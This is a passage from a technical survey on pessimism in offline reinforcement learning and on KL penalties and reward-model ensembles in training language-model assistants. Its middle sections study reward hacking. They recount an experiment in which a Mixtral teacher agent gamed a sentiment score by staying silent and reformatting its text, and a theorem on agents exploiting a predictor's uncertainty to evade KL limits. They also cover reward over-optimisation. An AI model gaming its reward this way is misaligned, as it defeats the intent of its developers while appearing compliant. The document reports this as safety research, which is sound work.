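Ni and colleagues reduce the dispute to a choice between two options, or arms. The first arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and otherwise gives nothing. The data contain many pulls of this arm and none of the second. To represent the uncertainty, they train an ensemble of networks to predict each arm's reward. The predictions are nearly the same for the first arm but vary about ten times as much for the second, with some above 0.5 and some below.

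The conservative agent subtracts a multiple $\lambda$ of this disagreement from the predicted reward, much as MOPO does. If $\lambda$ is large enough, the agent pulls the first arm every time, regardless of the second arm's true reward. The Bayesian agent, which has no penalty, pulls the second arm a few times and then settles on whichever arm looks better. In tests with 100 pulls, it collected slightly less reward than the conservative agent when the second arm was worse, and clearly more when the second arm was better.

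In a simple version of this strategy, the agent pulls the second arm ten times and keeps it only if at least six pulls give a reward. The table gives the average total reward over 100 pulls. Its last row assumes that every reward rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely at the start.

| True rate of second arm | First arm only | Ten-pull test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 46.8 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 79.1 |
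| Average over all rates | 50 | 60.2 |

The possible gain is much larger than the possible loss because the agent can drop a bad arm after ten pulls but keep a good one for the other ninety. If the agent had only ten pulls in total, it would gain nothing on average from the test.

The assumption of even starting odds matters just as much. People may have avoided the second arm because they already knew it was bad. Suppose that only one untried arm in five is good, with a rate of 0.8, and the rest have a rate of 0.2. The test then loses 1.8 points on average, and the agent needs about 32 more pulls to make up the loss.

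Ni and colleagues also prove that in some problems the Bayesian policy beats the worst-case policy by a definite margin, provided that the true environment is among those the agent considers. They prove only that such problems exist, and in the first row of the table the worst-case policy does better.

### Long simulations instead of penalties

In larger problems, dropping the penalty brings back the overestimation it was meant to control. Ni and colleagues address this with an algorithm called NEUBAY, short for "neutral Bayesian". It trains 100 networks to predict the next state and reward, and treats each as one possible environment. An agent with a memory then practises in these simulators. Each practice run uses a single network, so the agent can work out which environment it is in.

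In a run of $H$ steps, the agent adds up the predicted rewards and uses a Q-value only for what comes afterwards. The target for the first step is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{j}\,\hat r_{t+j+1}+\gamma^{H}Q(\hat h_{t+H},\hat a_{t+H})$$

where $\hat r$ is a predicted reward, and $\hat h$ and $\hat a$ are the simulated history and action. The factor $\gamma^H$ shrinks any error in the final Q-value. If $\gamma$ is 0.99 and that value is 100 points too high, the target is 95 points too high after a 5-step run and about 8 points too high after a 256-step run.

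Small prediction errors build up over long simulated runs. To limit this, NEUBAY ends a run when its networks' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the recorded data. Disagreement stops the run but never lowers a reward. The networks also use layer normalisation, which rescales their internal signals and so limits how far a predicted state can move in one step. In one test without it, the predicted states began to diverge after about ten steps.

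On most of the tasks with episodes of up to 1,000 steps, the longest quarter of NEUBAY's runs lasted at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task, whereas MOPO's runs typically last one to five. Run length strongly affected scores. On the dataset recorded during a Hopper agent's training, NEUBAY scored 110.6, compared with 95.1 when every run was fixed at 256 steps and 3.8 with runs of ten steps. When Ni and colleagues lowered the disagreement limit enough to keep most runs under about ten steps, agents scored 5 or less on 16 datasets, and their Q-values were far above the returns they earned.

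NEUBAY's design keeps some caution. The algorithm trains on a mixture of recorded and simulated steps, and Ni and colleagues describe a large share of recorded steps as a soft restraint on trusting the simulators too much.

### NEUBAY on 33 datasets

The table compares NEUBAY's average scores with those of the best conservative method that also uses a learned simulator. NeoRL uses the same three simulated robots as D4RL but has less varied data. Adroit is a simulated robotic hand. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot navigates a maze and gets a reward only at the goal.

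| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best conservative method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL robots | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL robots | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY is behind in every row, and on Adroit a refined version of TD3+BC, which uses no simulator, scored 35.2. But the comparison is demanding, because the right-hand column shows the best of a long list of methods. On the D4RL robots, CQL averaged 61.6 and a tuned version of MOPO averaged 70.3. NEUBAY also had the highest score yet on 7 of the 33 datasets, although only three of those gains were statistically significant.

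NEUBAY's results by type of data fit the two-armed example fairly well. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets of poor behaviour, where an agent has the most to gain from actions missing from the data, and on 5 of 7 datasets that mixed reasonable behaviour with some variety. It was among the best on only 3 of 15 datasets of reasonable but narrow behaviour, which give the networks little basis for predicting what other actions would do.

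Ni and colleagues then put the penalty back, scaling it to a comparable size across datasets. They left out five tasks on which NEUBAY scored close to zero.

| Benchmark | No penalty | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL robots | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL robots | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Adroit (3 tasks) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| AntMaze (4 tasks) | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

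Large penalties clearly hurt, but the case against small ones is weaker than it looks from the table. The penalised versions kept the other settings that had worked best without a penalty, which gives the unpenalised version an advantage. Scores on some datasets also improved a great deal with a penalty. On data from a partly trained Hopper agent, a penalty of 0.2 raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. Other datasets needed a different penalty, which a developer without access to the environment would struggle to find. The same difficulty applies to NEUBAY, since Ni and colleagues chose two of its settings for each dataset by testing policies in the real environment, as is common in such comparisons.

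Another experiment suggests that adaptation contributed little to most of the robot scores. When Ni and colleagues replaced the agent with one that has no memory, the average score fell only from 80.1 to 75.8 on D4RL and rose from 64.7 to 66.8 on NeoRL. These results mainly show that long simulations can replace penalties. Memory was essential on the four AntMaze tasks, where the agent without it scored 1.3 instead of 43.2, but the best conservative method also had its largest lead on AntMaze.

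### Preparing a policy to improve

Ni and colleagues generalize this line of work in a September 2026 position paper. They argue that if a policy will keep improving after deployment, offline training should produce an *adaptive policy prior*, a starting policy chosen partly for how well it can improve. Such a policy needs a memory so that experience can affect its later decisions. It also has to give uncertain actions enough probability that it sometimes tries them, and correct itself when they fail.

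The agent can improve just by reading its own history, with no change to the network. It can also plan ahead before each action, update the network temporarily for the task at hand, or train further for a long period.

Ni and colleagues' main argument concerns actions that offline training has almost eliminated. A policy that takes a useful action once in 10,000 attempts has a less than 10% chance of trying it in 1,000 attempts, whereas a policy that takes it once in 100 attempts will almost certainly try it. More online training may not fix this, because training raises the probability of actions that the agent has tried and seen succeed. The paper cites evidence that reinforcement learning on language models often reweights behaviour the model already had and seldom finds anything new.

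Ni and colleagues also consider objections that a defender of conservatism would make, including that value estimates outside the data are unreliable and that high-stakes uses call for caution anyway. They answer that long simulations can control the overestimation, and they accept that moderate conservatism may still be necessary. Their claim about long simulations is provisional, because they also list overestimation without conservatism as an open problem.

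Another reply is that offline training only needs to supply a stable starting point, and later training can handle adaptation. Ni and colleagues agree when new experience is plentiful, but argue that when it is scarce or expensive, a narrow starting policy may never recover the actions it lost. A third reply is that many offline methods already use memory or planning. Ni and colleagues answer that these methods mostly recombine recorded behaviour and aren't designed to learn anything new.

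The proposal has little direct evidence so far. Standard benchmarks test a fixed policy in a fixed environment and rarely measure whether the policy improves. Ni and colleagues suggest summing an agent's rewards over several episodes in each of a range of environments, so that what it learns in the first episode can raise its score in later ones.

### Relaxing pessimism as new data arrive

In offline-to-online training, an agent learns first from a record and then from its own experience, which raises the question of when it should stop being pessimistic. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvári, 2025) studies this question for repeated choices among arms. It compares the two kinds of score from the A, B and C example, one with a penalty for scarce data and one with a bonus. The penalty should work better when few choices remain, because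 the agent has little time to profit from what it discovers, and the bonus should work better when many remain. In the two-armed test above, the turning point is at about 42 total pulls when only one untried arm in five is good.

Sentenac and colleagues find that neither score is better across the whole range. They expect the turning point to depend on the problem, so a developer can't switch from one to the other at a set time. Their algorithm balances the two and stays competitive with both. Pessimism had a further advantage when they compared the agent with the behaviour policy, a comparison that matters to a hospital or company that already has a working procedure and doesn't want to do worse.

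*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents HiP3, a method that avoids fixing the degree of pessimism in advance by training a pool of policies in a learned simulator. Some are trained mostly for high predicted reward and others mostly for low uncertainty. Online, a second learner uses the current state to select which of a few policies from the pool will act, and updates only that policy. In the experiments that motivated the design, the most cautious policy adapted best when the online task matched the data, but the least cautious did when the task had changed.

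On twelve D4RL datasets where the task stayed the same, HiP3 averaged 88.6 after 100,000 online steps. Cal-QL, a descendant of CQL designed for this kind of training, averaged 65.7. An agent trained online for the same number of steps, without any recorded data, averaged 71.9. Offline training with a fixed degree of caution can therefore produce a worse agent than no offline training, though mainly when the data are poor. Cal-QL beat the agent trained from scratch on all three datasets that include expert behaviour.

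HiP3's performance still dips early in online fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning begins, HiP3 also ranks its pool of policies by running them on the real task, so a dangerous policy does damage before the ranking can exclude it. Estimating the ranking from data instead lowered average performance from 82.1 to 78.4 on the four changed tasks where the researchers tried it, which seems a small loss where a trial could do harm.

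### What the average leaves out

The case for exploring uncertain actions depends on the prior. Ghosh and colleagues proved in 2021 that an agent's average return over environments equals its expected return in the real environment, but only if the real environment is drawn from the prior. In practice, an ensemble of networks stands in for the posterior. The networks' predictions for the arm that nobody pulled depend on the same arbitrary factors that cause extrapolation error, so those factors also determine how attractive that arm looks.

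An ensemble can also miss rare dangers. Even if NEUBAY's 100 networks were sampled from the correct posterior, a danger with 1% probability would be absent from all of them 37% of the time. In those cases, worst-case planning over the same networks would miss it too.

Suppose, though, that the agent has the right probabilities. Trying the side street made sense because the agent could turn back, but memory doesn't help after an irreversible mistake. Let the first pull of the second arm have a probability $q$ of ending the run with no reward. With even starting beliefs, the ten-pull test then earns $60.2(1-q)$ on average, compared with 50 for the first arm, so an agent that maximises the average accepts any $q$ below about 17%. If failure also subtracts 1,000 points, the agent still accepts a risk of almost 1%. Over a hundred independent runs, a 1% risk leads to at least one failure about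 63% of the time.

A designer can make an averaging agent more careful by giving it a prior that allows for very low rewards, as Ebtekar and Cohen do. But the designer then has to decide how low those rewards might be and how likely they are, and an agent that expects terrible outcomes from unfamiliar actions will rarely explore. Ni and colleagues recommend NEUBAY for settings where the agent can be allowed to adapt during deployment, and suggest bringing back uncertainty penalties where safety is critical.

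## Does staying close to a language model keep an assistant safe?

All the cautious methods described so far need some way to tell familiar actions from unfamiliar ones. A robot's controller can compare a motor command with recorded commands, but almost every paragraph an assistant writes is new, so developers have commonly used a language model to judge familiarity. The model has learned from an enormous amount of human text, so the probability it gives an answer is a rough measure of how ordinary that answer is. Training can then penalise the assistant for drifting from that model.

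### The penalty

Developers usually train an assistant in three stages. They train a base model to predict text, fine-tune it on example answers, and then use reinforcement learning to raise the scores of the answers it generates. The standard objective for the last stage is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the assistant's answer, $r$ is the score and $\pi_0$ is a frozen reference model. The KL divergence is the average of $\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$ over the assistant's own answers, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the reference is often the fine-tuned model, not the base model. Implementations typically spread the penalty over the answer's tokens (words and word fragments) but add the score only at the end. If the assistant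 gives a token ten times the probability that the reference does, the penalty for that token is $2.3\beta$.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the policy that maximises this objective:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If one answer scores a point more than another and $\beta$ is 0.1, full optimisation multiplies the odds between them by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. With no penalty at all, the best policy gives only the highest-scoring answer, over and over. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would happen even if the score captured human preferences perfectly.

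The objective has the same structure as TD3+BC, with one term for reward and one for closeness to existing behaviour. An early version was called "conservative fine-tuning". Because it is a form of distribution matching, it also preserves the reference model's faults along with its strengths. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes that a KL penalty forces a trade-off between the return, which includes the penalty, and the probability of bad outputs. For example, if the reference model gives an offensive reply 1% of the time, and offensive replies score one point less than all others, the best policy at $\beta=0.5$ still gives one about 0.14% of the time.

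### Rare is not forbidden

Strict support can't serve as a boundary here, because a language model gives every token a nonzero probability, so every possible text has support. BEAR's minimum probability doesn't work for whole texts either. If each token of an ordinary 200-token answer has a probability of about 0.37, the whole answer has a probability of about $e^{-200}$, and a threshold low enough to include it would also include almost any other text.

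Excluding tokens below a probability threshold is practical, and the *DeepSeek-V3.2* report (2025) recommends it when a model generates answers for training. This keeps the text fluent but doesn't make it safe, because a harmful command can consist entirely of common tokens.

A KL penalty discourages unusual behaviour but doesn't forbid it. If the reference does something with probability $p$, an agent that always does it has a divergence of at least $\ln(1/p)$. A limit of 10 nats therefore lets an agent always do something that the reference does once in $e^{10}$ attempts, or about once in 22,000. If the agent needs to succeed only half the time, the same limit allows something that the reference does about once in two billion attempts. Only a probability of exactly zero under the reference would rule out a behaviour however large the limit, and language models never assign a probability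 of zero.

These penalties would be less worrying if they reflected what people do. But a language model can give a behavior low probability because people rarely behave that way, or because its training data included too few similar situations to estimate the probability well. The penalty treats the two cases alike, although the second is epistemic uncertainty.

### What a predictor cannot rule out

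In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show how an agent could exploit that uncertainty. They worry about an agent whose reward is slightly wrong, so that getting almost the maximum reward would mean doing something terrible. Developers want the penalty to keep such an agent close to a trusted policy, such as the behaviour of careful people, but they only have a model that has learned to predict that policy.

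The KL divergence isn't symmetric. Training a predictor makes the divergence from the people to the predictor small, so the predictor assigns a reasonable probability to whatever they do. The penalty makes the divergence from the agent to the predictor small. Neither limits the divergence from the agent to the people. Suppose people never take a certain action, and the predictor gives it a 1% chance but is otherwise accurate. The divergence from the people to the predictor is then only about 0.01 nats, and an agent that copies the predictor exactly incurs no penalty. But the agent takes the action 1% of the time, so its divergence from the people is infinite.

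A careful predictor has no evidence about what people would do in a new situation, so it has to treat a range of behaviours as possible. It should be especially slow to rule out simple behaviours, because simple patterns are often the right ones. An optimiser can then pick whichever of these behaviours earns the most reward.

An agent penalised for departing from a predictor of human behaviour may be penalised only once for a lasting change in what it does. Suppose the predictor assigns a 1% chance that people will respond to a strange event by staying silent from then on. An agent that stays silent for 1,000 steps after such an event incurs a total penalty of $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats, because each silent step raises the predicted probability of further silence. If the predictor had instead assigned silence an independent 1% chance at every step, the total penalty would have been about 4,600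 nats.

Cohen and colleagues' theorem makes this precise for an ideal predictor, $\xi$, which uses a method called Solomonoff induction. It averages over every computable way of generating the data, with the same kind of prior as before, which halves the weight for every extra bit of program length. People choose the first actions, which $\xi$ learns to imitate, and the agent acts afterwards. Let $U$ be the agent's utility function, $h$ its history so far, and $E$ an event that has just happened for the first time. For any target $v$ below the best achievable value, there is a policy $\pi$ with

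$$V^{\pi}(h)>v\quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi)\;<\;d+K(U)+K(E)+K\big(v\,\xi(h)\big)$$

The divergence is in bits and covers the rest of the agent's life. $K$ of an object is the length of the shortest program that computes it, $d$ is a constant, and $\xi(h)$ is the probability the predictor gave to the history. The published theorem divides the right-hand side by $\log 2$, which makes the bound slightly looser than the one proved. The theorem means that after any simple new event, some policy gets nearly the maximum reward while staying close to the predictor, however well the people behaved.

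The proof takes each program in the predictor's mixture and adds a modified copy, which behaves identically until $E$ happens and then pursues reward. The modification adds at most $\Delta$ bits, the sum on the right, so the copy starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the original's weight. As in Cohen and Hutter's 2020 proof, no data from before $E$ can change that ratio. When $E$ happens, the predictor therefore assigns at least a $2^{-\Delta}$ share of its weight to the reward-seeking policy, and an agent that follows that policy diverges from the predictor by at most $\Delta$ bits. Cohen and Hutter's agent was safe because it was pessimistic about such a copy.

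The size of the bound depends on program lengths that nobody has measured. The last term is the length needed to specify $v\,\xi(h)$, a number that determines when the search for a good policy stops. Cohen and colleagues note that $v$ can be chosen to make this number simple. Even so, if the predictor gave the history a probability of around $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$, specifying a suitable number might take 30 or 40 bits. If all four terms came to 85 bits, the bound would be 59 nats, far more than the budgets in the experiment below, so a tight enough limit could still hold the agent back. But the limit would have to cover the agent's whole life. An assistant that diverged from its reference by an average of 0.01 nats per token would use up 59 nats in about 5,900 tokens. The agent could also save its budget by imitating the predictor until a suitable event occurred.

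More training data barely helps, because the bound doesn't depend directly on how long people acted before the agent took over. A longer record already contains more of the simple events, so the simplest one still to come takes more bits to describe. But Cohen and colleagues proved that this number of bits grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses the arrival of time steps with very short descriptions, such as powers of ten. Another such step always lies ahead, though it may come long after any real agent has stopped running. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

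Replacing the KL divergence with another measure could make things worse. Under a limit on total variation distance, which measures how much probability the agent moves from some actions to others, the best policy raises the probability only of reward-maximising actions. A limit of 0.1 would let the agent take such an action 10% of the time, even if it knew the trusted policy exactly and that policy never took the action. A KL limit would at least rule out the action in that case.

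### A teacher that stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation. The unmodified Mixtral base model wrote the student's lines and was also the reference for the agent. A separate model scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward after each reply. The conversation ended after 256 tokens.

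The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty per token but could not tune it. A weak penalty no longer restrained the agent once it found a rewarding strategy, and a strong one kept it from learning much. They then built a limit into the policy, which guaranteed that the total divergence over a conversation stayed within a set budget. Training lasted six million steps, and the budget rose gradually over the first half. Three agents had a final budget of 20 nats and four had 10, though the researchers discarded one of the four because it had learned too little.

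The teachers learned to say nothing instead of encouraging the student. The student then tended to say nothing too, and each empty reply counted as neutral, which earned 0.5. Because the conversation had a fixed length, silence left room for more replies. For example, twenty empty replies would earn 10 points, while five enthusiastic ones worth 0.9 each would earn 4.5. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit in still more turns. A budget of 10 nats was too small for that, and the teacher managed to stay silent only part of the time.

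The agents used much of their divergence budget in the first few turns. Once the transcript contained several empty lines, the base model assigned a high probability to more of them, so continuing added very little divergence. The researchers then doubled the conversation to 512 tokens and kept the total budget the same. This should have halved the divergence per token, but the share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should track the total divergence over a conversation instead of the average per token.

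They then asked another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, to compare pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it chose the more heavily optimised teacher.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

If the base model perfectly reproduced the conversations in its training data, an agent with a 10-nat budget could consistently adopt only behaviour found in at least one in 22,000 of them. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one teacher in 22,000 repeatedly says nothing to a student who has just said something like "I didn't want to bother you." The agent was therefore probably more than 10 nats from real conversations, even though it stayed within 10 nats of the base model. This is a judgement, since nobody counted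 the conversations.

The experiment shows that an optimiser can steer a real language model into simple, unhelpful behaviour while keeping the KL divergence small. It doesn't show a catastrophe, and it covers one model, one task and six usable training runs. It also doesn't test the claim that policies with nearly maximal reward tend to be simple, because silence was simple here for reasons specific to this scoring rule. The experiment didn't include an agent without a KL limit, so the results don't show how much harm the limit prevented.

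The theory has a bigger gap, because no computer can run Solomonoff induction and neural networks may not leave as many possibilities open as it does. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) found the opposite error in robot control, where networks became far too certain of their predictions away from the demonstrations. A penalty based on such a network would hold an agent tightly to a bad guess. Either error makes the penalty an unreliable limit on the agent in new situations, but the two errors need different remedies.

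### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary predictor used as the reference with a pessimistic imitator, which Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda had designed earlier. The imitator ranks its models of the demonstrator from highest to lowest posterior weight. It keeps each model whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any remaining model gives it.

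Suppose three models disagree about what a teacher would do next.

| Model | Belief | Answer | Ask a question | Say nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Ordinary average | | 0.765 | 0.225 | 0.01 |
| Pessimistic imitator | | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 |

A budget of 4.6 nats is enough for an agent to choose silence when its reference is the ordinary average, but no budget is large enough when the reference is the pessimistic imitator. The pessimistic imitator's probabilities add up to only 0.80, and it asks a person for help the other 20% of the time.

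If the imitator keeps the true demonstrator in its set of models, it never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. A policy within 10 nats of the imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of the demonstrator, a protection the ordinary predictor doesn't provide. To keep the true demonstrator in the set forever with probability $1-\delta$, $\alpha$ has to be smaller than $\delta$ times the demonstrator's prior weight. With a prior weight of one in a thousand and a 1% risk of failure, $\alpha$ has to be below 0.00001, so the imitator must keep some very unlikely models.

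The drawback is again that the imitator has to ask for help. Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum over all time, so the probability approaches zero, but possibly slowly. A probability of $t^{-0.34}$ at step $t$ would satisfy the theorem, and the imitator would ask about 14,000 times in its first million steps.

Nobody has a practical version, because the exact method would have to search through every plausible program. Cohen and colleagues say that a workable approximation may need new ideas. An ensemble of language models is the obvious candidate, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend one where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every important possibility. The models may well share the same mistakes, as the Q-networks tested alongside CQL did.

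When the output is language, plausible models will disagree about wording even when they agree about what to say. If this disagreement left 1% of the probability unassigned at each token, the imitator would ask for help during more than 99% of 500-token answers. A useful version would probably have to compare the meaning or effects of answers instead of their tokens. Even then, Cohen and colleagues expect only "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance", because any limit on inhuman behaviour also limits what a superhuman system can do.

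### What developers use now

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that all leading language models used KL regularisation. Published training methods have since diverged, partly because much training is now in mathematics, programming and tool use, where a program can often check the result. One common algorithm, GRPO, generates several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

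GRPO's original form restrains the model with a KL penalty, which measures its distance from a fixed reference, and with clipping. Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability too far from its value under the recent version of the model that generated the answers. This stabilises training but doesn't limit the total change, because the comparison moves along with the model. If each batch raised a token's probability by 28%, a token that started at 1 in 22,000 could become almost certain after about 41 batches.

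Many developers now keep the clipping and drop the penalty. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a large open model, describes removing the KL penalty from its training on reasoning tasks "to accelerate RL improvement". Its algorithm relies on clipping and discards tokens whose probabilities differ by more than a factor of two between the software that generates answers and the software that trains on them. Two smaller projects, *DeepTool* (2026), which trains a model to use tools, and *VideoGen-Agent* (2026), which trains agents to generate videos, set the penalty's coefficient to zero.

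Other methods keep the penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* includes it but reports that the best strength varies by subject, and that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics. Its training also skips low-scoring answers from which the model has already drifted too far. *RewardFlow* (2026), a method for training agents over many steps, penalizes drift from a fixed model. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) applies a penalty only to tokens that the reward neither encourages nor discourages, and also trains the model to imitate the original model's answers to general questions. These two measures protect existing skills while letting the rewarded behaviour change.

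Experiments suggest that the penalty's effect depends on the task and on how long training lasts. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), a small model trained with GRPO averaged 53.4% on five mathematics benchmarks with the penalty and 54.0% without it. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) found that the penalty had no noticeable effect on training. In *APO* (2025), a model trained on images and text improved faster at reasoning without the penalty but later declined. With the penalty, it kept improving and did better on general tests.

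The penalties that remain may also be too weak to restrain much. In one test from *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026), a coefficient of 0.001 did not stop the reward from crashing to zero at around step 900, although a sufficiently strong penalty did stabilise a different algorithm. At the optimum given by Korbak and colleagues' formula, that coefficient would let a one-point difference in reward multiply the odds between two answers by $e^{1000}$. Real training stops long before that optimum, so the length of training may restrain the model more than the penalty does. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) also shows that the usual implementation in GRPO gives a biased estimate of the penalty's gradient, an error that DeepSeek says it corrected in V3.2.

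Some developers keep a strong penalty but regularly reset the reference to the latest version of the model. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, explain why this helps. A penalty relative to the base model has to be weak if the model is to improve much. In their example, the base model gives the best answer at least one time in six, but a basic training algorithm makes that answer exponentially rare even as the average reward rises. The weak penalty counteracts this only after the answer has become rare. With regular resets, the penalty can be strong in each round, and the model can still reach the best answer over many rounds. Huang and colleagues find versions of this approach in the published methods of DeepSeek and of Kimi, another Chinese model family. The method in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*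 (2025) also updates its reference periodically.

Resets make training more efficient, but they give up the fixed boundary. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that, if every round reaches its optimum, the policy after $i$ rounds is the same as if it had been trained against the original reference with a penalty of $\beta/i$. With $\beta=1$, if one answer scores a point higher than another, one round multiplies its odds relative to the other by 2.7, and ten rounds multiply them by 22,000. In practice, resetting the reference and weakening the penalty can still give different results, since the same paper found that resets worked better.

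DeepSeek used the KL divergence for a different purpose in training its next model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes first training more than ten specialist models with reinforcement learning, in subjects such as mathematics and programming. DeepSeek then trained a single model to minimise a weighted sum of its divergences from the specialists on text that it generated itself. GLM-5's training ends similarly, with earlier versions of the model as teachers, to recover skills lost during training. A small divergence at this stage means that the final model behaves like its teachers, so if a specialist has learned to exploit a flaw in its reward, the penalty favours copying the exploit.

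## Do penalties for uncertain rewards work in training assistants?

A KL penalty doesn't depend on how likely the reward model is to be wrong about an answer. Offline reinforcement learning suggests lowering the reward specifically for answers that the reward model can't score reliably. This works only if developers can measure the reward model's uncertainty, and measuring uncertainty proved difficult even for the Q-networks of simulated robots.

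### When a higher score means a worse answer

Over-optimisation occurs when training keeps raising a reward model's score after true quality has started to fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned from those labels. The researchers then optimised an assistant against a proxy and tracked the assistant's gold score.

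They used both reinforcement learning and a simpler method, best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Best-of-$n$ has a KL divergence of $\ln n-(n-1)/n$ from the original model, or about 5.9 nats for $n=1{,}000$. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold scores followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d)\qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d)$$

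where $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the proxy. Under the best-of-$n$ formula, if quality peaks at 4 nats, the whole gain is gone by 16. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$. A KL penalty acted like stopping early. It didn't improve the gold score at any given divergence, although they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

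Over-optimisation happens for the same reason that untried treatments are overvalued, because optimisation selects the answers that the reward model overrates. However, an assistant usually gets one score for a finished answer, so no long chain of Bellman updates carries the overestimate back to earlier steps.

Selection alone doesn't explain why quality falls. If true quality were normally distributed and each score added independent, normally distributed noise to it, answers with higher scores would still be better on average, though by less than the difference in their scores. Gao and colleagues make this point and conclude that something else must contribute to the decline. Thin coverage is a plausible cause, because it makes errors grow as answers become less like the ones people judged.

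Overoptimisation still occurs without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the assistant directly on people's comparisons of answers, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods.

More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

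$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\;K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL budget. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify only about 2.3 more nats of optimisation. The theory assumes independent, normally distributed rewards. In the experiments, the predicted dependence on $M$ fitted well, but for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fitted about equally well.

### Scoring with several reward models

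If rewards are a linear function of known features, a developer can calculate a confidence width for each answer and subtract it from the answer's estimated reward, much as pessimistic value iteration does. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 proof that this can succeed where using the estimate alone fails. With neural reward models, researchers usually train several and treat their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty.

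Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested two pessimistic ways of combining the scores $R_1,\dots,R_k$. One takes the lowest score. The other subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average:

$$R_{\text{low}}=\min_i R_i\qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{var}}=\bar R-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(R_i)$$

Suppose five reward models score three answers, and $\lambda$ is 0.5.

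| Answer | True quality | Five scores | Average | Average minus half the variance | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9, 4.0 | 1.20 | 0.19 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.4 | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 2.00 | 1.99 | 1.8 |

The average ranks B above A because one model badly overrates B, and both pessimistic rules correct this. Neither rule helps with C, which all five models overrate.

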